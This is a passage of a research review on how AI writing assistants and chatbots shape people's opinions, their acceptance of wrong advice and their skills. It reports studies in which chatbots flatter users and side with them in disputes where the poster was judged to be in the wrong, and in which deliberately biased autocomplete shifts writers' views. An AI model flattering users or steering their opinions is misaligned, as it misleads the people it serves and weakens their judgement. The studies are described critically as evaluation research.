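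One comparison tests part of this explanation. A third group in the testing experiment had no autocomplete but read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing. Their opinions moved less than the autocomplete group's, so the information in the arguments cannot explain the whole effect. But they saw the list only once, while the autocomplete phrases appeared at each pause and continued the writer's own sentence. Greater exposure or better timing might therefore explain the difference.

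About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, yet their views also moved towards the AI's. This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which people come to believe the words they accept. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a particular mechanism. A stricter test could have one person write with suggestions while another watches the same screen. If writing causes the shift, the writer's views should move further than the observer's.

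A suggestion can also shape the work of someone who rejects it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their sessions with an opinionated assistant, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Interviewees described dropping their own train of thought to judge the text on the screen. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Some who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, and so still wrote about a subject the AI had introduced.

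In the recorded sessions, people who saw at least one suggestion on a subject had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Some of this association probably arose because people's writing influenced the suggestions. Autocomplete continues what a person has already typed, so someone who mentions bullying will tend to get suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

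These writers did some checking. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds they spent on the essay, and although they took about 31% of their text from the AI, they finished only 7.5% faster than people without it. But Bhat and colleagues found that they mostly checked whether they agreed with a suggestion, or at least didn't object to it. Few asked what else they might have said. One participant read each suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, then began pressing tab before finishing them. This looks like automation complacency developing within a few minutes, though it is only one person's account.

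### Why warnings did not help

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. The team had expected the advance warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

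A warning about misinformation prompts people to look for false claims, but a biased suggestion may contain none. One of Bhat's interviewees had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up accepting critical points, because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". To correct for this bias, a writer has to think of the arguments the assistant left out. A notice at the top of the page doesn't supply those arguments, and the suggestions keep interrupting the writer's thinking.

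Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. The experiments did not test this habit, but it addresses the likely problem more directly than a warning does. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the biased suggestions as people write.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy pushes each person further in the direction they already lean, unlike biased autocomplete, which pulls everyone towards the same position. The main experiments on its effects are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The team first compared 11 models with people, and reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often.

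This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, so the relative difference is larger. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models did so 38 to 55 points more often, so even the least flattering one endorsed users about twice as often as people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a third set, which consisted of statements about harmful or dishonest actions.

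These percentages have two limitations. Reddit users are not representative of people in general, and their verdict on a dispute is only a popular opinion. The rates also leave out replies that did not clearly endorse or reject the action. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the preprint of the same paper, shows that this excluded most replies to the general requests, leaving a median of 885 per model out of 3,027. A model that usually gives practical tips without passing judgement could therefore have a high endorsement rate. When the researchers tried several other ways of counting, the models still endorsed users far more often than people did.

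### What flattery did to people's judgement

The *Science* paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the third, a live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving somebody out of an event, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half of them used a version that took their side, and the other half used one that did not.

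After the live chat, people who had used the flattering AI rated themselves as more in the right than those who had used the unflattering one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the hypothetical disputes: up to two points for being in the right and about one and a half for making amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the unflattering AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one. This may be partly because the flattering replies rarely mentioned how the other person might see things.

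Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) also reports that people rated the flattering and unflattering versions as equally objective. Telling participants whether an answer came from a person or an AI did not protect them, and neither did giving the AI a more machine-like tone. Like the warnings about autocomplete, these labels gave people no information about the other side of the case.

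The comparison in the live experiment makes the harm hard to measure, however. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed the flattering AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other AI to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of praise and condemnation. For example, if a neutral conversation would have left people at 4.5 on the seven-point scale, flattery might have raised them to 5 and criticism lowered them to 4. The researchers also deliberately asked about real disputes that were ambiguous, so it is unclear who was right, and some people may have had nothing to apologise for.

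Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives and used a second pass by the model to remove any approving language. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with one of the two chatbots. After a single conversation, the flattered group did not blame the other person more than the neutral group did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that part of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the AI that criticised people, though it doesn't overturn those findings, because Cheng's team asked different questions.

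### Assistants that nobody has biased on purpose

The autocomplete experiments show what a company or government could do by planting a bias, but they probably overstate what happens by default, because no ordinary product, as far as anyone knows, has instructions to argue for a position such as support for fracking. When Jakesch and colleagues were building their tool, GPT-3 began to follow participants who argued firmly for one side, so the researchers had to insert a further instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to restore the planted bias. Without such instructions, autocomplete may agree with the writer more often than it opposes her, which would make it a mild form of flattery and a way for AI to amplify people's existing biases.

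In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested assistants without any planted bias. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or finished paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 readers, who did not know which texts involved AI, rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales when AI had helped.

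Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. As in the autocomplete experiments, a warning had no detectable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help either. The researchers cut the exaggeration by 55% by picking whichever of several drafts was predicted to distort least. But writers then preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, because the drafts also sounded less confident and less clear. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval would have little reason to make that change.

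The resident who is mildly against the new homes may therefore send the council a letter that sounds certain. If people come to believe what they have written, she may also become more certain herself. This second effect is a guess, because Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, and the experiments that found a change in writers' own opinions used bias that the researchers had planted.

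The effect on a population depends heavily on whether products lean the same way. Naaman points out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an American election, but those people would all have to move in the same direction. The exaggeration that Röttger's team found would not cancel out between products, because no two of the three models produced significant distortions in opposite directions. It would make both supporters and opponents of the homes sound surer than they are, but would not necessarily help either side win.

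Flattery varies widely between products. On the Reddit disputes, The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini sided with the poster 18% of the time and a Qwen model from Alibaba 79%, so developers have considerable control over it. Cheng's team ran these tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so the figures are a poor guide to any particular assistant today. Companies still have an incentive to make assistants flattering, because users like being told they are right. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

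### Do the shifts last?

The autocomplete researchers measured opinions only shortly after people had finished writing, so nobody knows whether the half-point shift lasts a week. It might fade, since the effect of a persuasive chat had mostly gone after ten months, and a few suggested phrases seem a weaker influence than a debate. But Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion in which people were more influenced by arguments they had produced or developed themselves than by other people's. Someone who writes with the same tool every day would also encounter its bias repeatedly, though only when writing about a subject on which it has one.

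The evidence on repeated flattery is better. Ibrahim's team randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise or had done it, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend, so that agreement could do harm.

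After three weeks, the flattered group scored about the same as the neutral group on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong (d = 0.01). They did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person, and they felt no more certain of their views across the sessions. With around 340 people in each group, the study could have missed a small decline in humility but probably not a large one. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of flattery make people generally closed-minded, although participants rated their own humility and the researchers did not test how well they checked claims.

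The flattering chatbot made people less satisfied with their real-world social contact, which they rated 5.51 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering chatbot were more likely to feel that they had discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26).

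These effects are small, but they bear on whether people check what an AI tells them. Someone who has been flattered into a bad decision can still discover the mistake by talking to a friend who disagrees. But if the chatbot leaves her feeling that she has already talked it through, she is less likely to have that conversation, even though her ability to reason is unchanged.

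## Experiments on accepting wrong advice

Most questions in the persuasion and flattery experiments had no agreed answer, so it was hard to tell whether people who changed their minds had made a mistake. Other researchers have tested the second step of the worry, that people accept AI output unchecked, by giving people questions with a right answer and an AI that sometimes gets it wrong. People often follow the wrong advice, though far more in some settings than in others, and if the AI is usually right they can still get more answers right than they would alone.

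### Lessons from cockpits and control rooms

Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and in a commission error, they act on a wrong recommendation. The resident in the meadow case would make an omission error if she ignored flooding because the chatbot never mentioned it, and a commission error if she repeated its false claim that the meadow is a nature reserve. The experiments below mainly test commission errors, so they provide little evidence about what people miss when an AI leaves something out.

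People become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable, partly because checking it finds errors less often. If a system gets one decision in ten wrong, an operator who checks every decision finds an error about once in ten checks. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, she makes about 999 checks that find nothing for each error she finds, and each check takes time from something else. Monitoring a reliable system less is therefore partly sensible, but it leaves people least prepared for the rarest failures.

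Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners were susceptible to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Most of those systems did one narrow job, whereas a chatbot answers questions about almost anything and gives reasons. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its area.

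### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question suggests a quick but wrong answer. Gizmodo's *Cognitive Surrender Is a New and Useful Term* gives a well-known example. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people think of 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is five.

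Participants with AI could use or ignore a chat window running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. In the third, 450 people had it for every puzzle except one. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right.

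| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate with and without AI, but there was no clear sign that it changed how much right advice helped them or wrong advice hurt them.

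Incentives and feedback made people more selective about the chatbot's advice. Among those who consulted it when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20% to 42%. People also followed right answers slightly more often. But they improved even more when they worked without AI, so the harm from wrong advice didn't shrink. It lowered their scores by about 12 points without incentives and feedback, and by 19 points with them. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The feedback may have mattered more, since it showed people that the chatbot was unreliable.

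### What the 80% figure measures

The most quoted result is that people accepted the AI's wrong answers about 80% of the time. That figure (79.8%) comes from the first experiment and covers only puzzles on which the participant had opened the chat. Participants opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Across all three experiments, participants who had opened the chat followed wrong answers 73% of the time.

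Even these lower figures overstate the AI's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people already find tempting. Participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot might have given the same answer without it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, but it averages over everyone with access, including people who never opened the chat. Regular users were affected more. In the second experiment, people without a time limit who used the chatbot at least twice got 80% of the puzzles right when its answer was right and 20% when it was wrong.

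Shaw and Nave count every accepted wrong answer as cognitive surrender, but they could not observe how much participants thought before accepting one. Some may have read the explanation, tried to check it and found it convincing, which would be a failure of skill. The third experiment suggests that willingness also matters, because people rejected twice as many wrong answers when they had money and feedback to motivate them. Skill and willingness both seem to play a part, since people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were less likely to.

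### Giving up on "I don't know"

A careful person who cannot check an answer can also decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to do this, in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered incorrectly almost every time. Participants could leave any answer blank or say they didn't know.

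In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of all the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. So the AI not only filled gaps in people's knowledge but also led some of them to get questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

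The researchers then paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. When every question came with a reminder of these stakes, people with AI consulted it less and answered "I don't know" to 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without AI did so for 41%. Based on the average results, someone with AI would lose about six cents per question and someone without it about half a cent. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on screen automatically, as summaries now do in search engines, and participants again almost never answered "I don't know".

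Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. But participants probably did not know that these questions were unusually hard for an AI. Under the payment rule, answering is the better bet for anyone who is more than 50% sure, and people with AI and money at stake reported being about 74% confident. If they meant that as a probability, they were right to answer, and their mistake was overconfidence. The researchers have not tested an AI that is usually right, where fewer people saying "I don't know" could be an improvement. The stakes partly restored people's willingness to hold back, so the researchers conclude that AI had reduced it. They did not test whether people persist less once the AI is gone.

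### Doctors and wrong advice

Quiz participants have little expertise and little to lose, so trials with doctors are a harder test of whether people accept wrong advice from AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Researchers randomly gave them either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious mistakes planted among them, and those who received the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. This fits the older finding that training doesn't prevent automation bias. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, though, so the course may still have reduced the bias.

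A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to help doctors notice the errors. 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike the general warnings about biased autocomplete, which had failed, the traffic light showed doctors which recommendations to doubt. But it would not help with an error that all the models shared, and some doctors may just have transferred their trust from ChatGPT to the light.

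Specialists do not always adopt an AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Doctors harmfully adopted its error in 12 of those 120 readings, which is 10% of them and 0.2% of all readings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller pathology experiment in which experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. The bias rate of 7% is the share of all assessments switched from right to wrong, so it cannot be compared with Shaw and Nave's 80%.

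*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows what doctors did when the AI was wrong. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, an AI system that looks up medical literature, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no control group, so a few of the corrections may have come from having a second look.

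When the doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65%. They may have resisted better than the puzzle-solvers because they knew more, or because they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Of these 48 cases, doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 where none of the citations seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have judged the citations more generously. The doctors did check the AI's answer, but against evidence the AI had selected, much as people in the persuasion trials weighed facts that a chatbot had chosen.

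The form of an AI's explanation also affects whether people accept wrong advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. One possible reason is that doctors can find a faulty step in a chain of reasoning but have nothing to test in a list. Explanations are not a dependable safeguard, however. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of the clinical trials, cites another experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

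### When it pays to defer

Sceptics object that there is nothing wrong with deferring to a better judge. Shaw and Nave partly agree, and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Whether it pays can be worked out from a simple formula, in which *a* is the share of questions that the AI gets right:

Accuracy with AI = *a* × P(correct when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × P(correct when the AI is wrong)

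Suppose a person scores 70% alone. With an AI's help, she is correct 95% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right on 90% of questions, she scores 87.5%. If it is right on half of them, she scores 57.5% and would do better alone. She breaks even when the AI's accuracy *a* is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 0.67. So she can accept four out of five of the AI's errors and still benefit, as long as it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

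The results of Shaw and Nave's first experiment give a break-even point of only 0.36, meaning that people would benefit on average from a chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time. The experiment is the best-known demonstration of cognitive surrender, but people with access to its chatbot, which was right about half the time, averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy, however. In the third experiment, people with incentives and feedback scored 64% alone and 63% with AI, because people who do better alone need a more accurate AI to benefit.

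The dermatologists' results support the sceptics more strongly. CORA was right in 87.5% of the cases they judged, so they would have scored five points higher by accepting every answer. They lost those points mainly by keeping their own wrong answers when CORA was right. *AI Consilium* describes two randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. People also make mistakes by overriding a good system, and an experiment that tests only wrong advice does not measure those mistakes.

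But a person can use the formula only if she knows how accurate the AI is on the question she is asking. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that people who see an AI do well at one task tend to assume it is competent at others, and may, for instance, rely on a companion chatbot in a mental health crisis. The film experiments exploited this kind of uneven competence. If a chatbot is right on 95% of planning law questions but only 30% of questions about local flood risks, the person in the example would score about 43% on flooding with its help and 70% without it. The answers would sound equally sure on both subjects, so she would have no warning that she had moved from one to the other.

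Her ability to catch errors may also change as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, and she relaxes so much that she is correct only 5% of the time when it is wrong, down from 20%. She now scores 94%, so her complacency has barely lowered her score. But if the AI then meets an unfamiliar kind of case and its accuracy drops to 50%, her score falls to 50%, while someone who had stayed alert would score 57.5%. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators, whose reliance on automation serves them well until it fails.

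The formula also gives all errors equal weight, which doctors cannot do because missing a melanoma is worse than performing an unnecessary biopsy. And it applies only to questions with a right answer. The chatbot may be better than the resident at judging whether the flood assessment follows the rules, but it has no similar advantage in judging how much the meadow should matter to her.

### Making people think first

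The sceptics' argument implies that people need to be more selective about AI advice, which is different from relying on it less. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they barely told them apart. Cognitive forcing is meant to make people more selective by making them think before they can accept an answer. For example, a program may hide the AI's recommendation until users have committed to their own answer, or ask them why the recommendation might be wrong.

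*AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, reports that in one-off decisions, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The methods did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. In earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

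Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer tasks. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the drafts. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step in it changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but that group accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts only when compared with the what-if group, and neither exercise differed significantly from no exercise.

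This result calls for caution for other reasons too. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation, yet 45 people finished in the assumptions group and 60 in the group without an exercise. If the exercise led more people to quit, those who stayed may have been the more careful ones. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the four groups in the opposite order. It also reversed the finding that people did worse on the flawed drafts, so that analysis may have had the scores the wrong way round.

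The exercises did not noticeably increase the mental effort that participants reported. Participants rated the what-if exercise as the more helpful of the two, but it was associated with the most over-reliance, so a company that chose between them by asking its users would probably have picked the worse design.

Forcing can also backfire by making people doubt good advice. Suppose an exercise raises the example user's success rate from 20% to 40% when the AI is wrong, but lowers it from 95% to 90% when the AI is right. Her overall success rate rises from 72.5% to 75% if the AI is right 70% of the time, but falls from 87.5% to 85% if it is right 90% of the time. With these figures, the exercise helps only when the AI's accuracy is below 80%, so it would make more sense to interrupt people on questions the AI tends to get wrong than on every question.

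## Experiments on thinking after the AI is removed

The third step of the worry is that people's skill or willingness to check declines. The wrong-advice experiments can't show whether people would think worse without AI, because participants still had it when they made their mistakes. To test this, researchers let some people work with AI, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. In several randomised trials, the people who had used AI did worse, mostly where it had given them answers. In others they did better, and none of the trials clearly shows that people lost a skill they already had.

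A low score after the AI is removed can mean that people have lost a skill, or that they never gained it because they missed practice the comparison group got. It can also mean that people try less hard just after an AI has done the work for them, an effect that might be gone by the next morning.

### Fractions and reading

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had a chat window with GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chat window without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and they saw the correct solution if they got one wrong.

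The second experiment repeated the first with improvements. The third used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. They asked how the writer of one short text would respond to the argument in another. Answering such questions is closer to critical thinking than solving fraction problems is.

| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
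|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

The first experiment has a serious flaw in how it excluded participants. To leave out people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues analysed only those who had solved at least three of the first 12 problems. But people with the AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were already weak at fractions. If everyone removed would have failed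 all three final problems, the two full groups would have scored about 55% each and the gap would vanish. That assumption is extreme, but because the exclusions could explain the whole gap, the first experiment cannot establish how large the effect is, or even that there is one.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed the second experiment to fix it. Everyone tried three easy problems before anyone had AI, and the researchers excluded people who got none right. This time the exclusions removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other group. The group without AI also had a side panel of worked examples they had already seen, which disappeared before the final problems so that both groups saw a sudden change on screen. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (d = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). Among people who had solved all three easy problems,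 the AI group scored 78% and the other group 85%. The effect on fractions therefore seems real but small.

### Did asking for answers do the damage?

In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This difference doesn't by itself show that answers harm people and hints don't.

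But people chose what to ask the AI. Someone who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers and will also rush or skip the last three problems, whether or not the AI has changed her. Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison is not necessarily causal. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, but easy problems are a poor measure of how patient people are or how they cope with harder ones.

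The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI at all, and they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Both had done the same work unaided, and having access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so these people were probably more able or keener from the start. Counting them separately will make the rest of the AI group look worse than the comparison group even if using the AI had no effect.

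The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later got 3.42 items right per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but those who asked may have found the puzzles harder.

### Effort or ability?

Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as unsolved, so part of the gap in solving comes from people skipping more problems. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving: nine of 17 points, three of six, and seven of 13. Even if people could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the shortfall. The rest consists of wrong answers, which could come from weaker skill or hurried work.

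The comparison group had also just had more practice. They had worked through about a dozen fraction problems themselves and seen the solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had been copying. Some of the gap may therefore come from learning that the AI group missed.

The pay gave participants little reason to persist, because they earned about $3 however well they did and the researchers told them so. Glessmer (2026) objects in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a post on a teaching blog, that this rewards speed, and that people who had been encouraged to use AI and then suddenly lost it had no reason to start thinking hard. She doubts that the effect lasts beyond the session.

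Flat pay cannot explain the gap by itself, because both groups had it. It may explain why losing the AI made people give up, since each problem now took more work for the same money. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. If that is the main cause, paying for right answers should shrink the gap, much as money and feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more of the chatbot's errors. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and because they tested people immediately after removing the AI, they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

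### Schoolchildren and chess players

Students have more reason to try, because they will need what they learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no AI.

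The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot, equivalent to scoring about 41 marks instead of 50. The tutor largely prevented this loss, but the students who had used it did no better than those who had never had a chatbot. Practice grades were therefore a very poor guide to what students had learned. Because the researchers decided which chatbot each student used, this trial gives much better evidence than Liu's survey question that the form of the help matters.

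Two of the same researchers then worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a 12-week trial with 216 members of chess clubs, about half of them aged 18 or under. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all the players trained on an app that alerted them when a position contained an especially good move and gave feedback after they moved. Half the players also had a button that revealed the best move.

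Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Those with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 by the last. They understood the drawback, and one told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on". More motivated players lost less, but stronger players lost no less than beginners. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the gap remained when the researchers retested the players weeks later, so a temporary drop in effort cannot explain it.

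Both groups improved at chess, however, so this was slower learning, not a loss of skill. The trial compared two kinds of AI help and had no randomly assigned group that trained without AI. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who did not take part, though those members may have been less keen to begin with.

Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing fewer games would have cut their improvement from 64% to about 49%, so most of the gap must have come from something else. Poulidis and his colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Help with trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. In a survey afterwards, 40% of the players who had the button said they would prefer no tips at all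 in future training.

### Programmers and essay writers

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Engineers with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz about the library (d = 0.74) and did not finish significantly faster. Because the library was new to them, the lower scores mean they had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. Screen recordings suggested that engineers who engaged with the AI's output learned more than those who delegated the task. But the engineers chose how to work, so, as in the fractions experiment, the difference may reflect who chose each approach.

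*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with 55 students. Immediately after a programming session, 85% of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. At a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. On one of the tasks, though, the students without AI had worked for 11.4 minutes and the AI users for only 5.9, and people can be expected to forget code they did not write. Programmers can also understand a program without being able to quote it.

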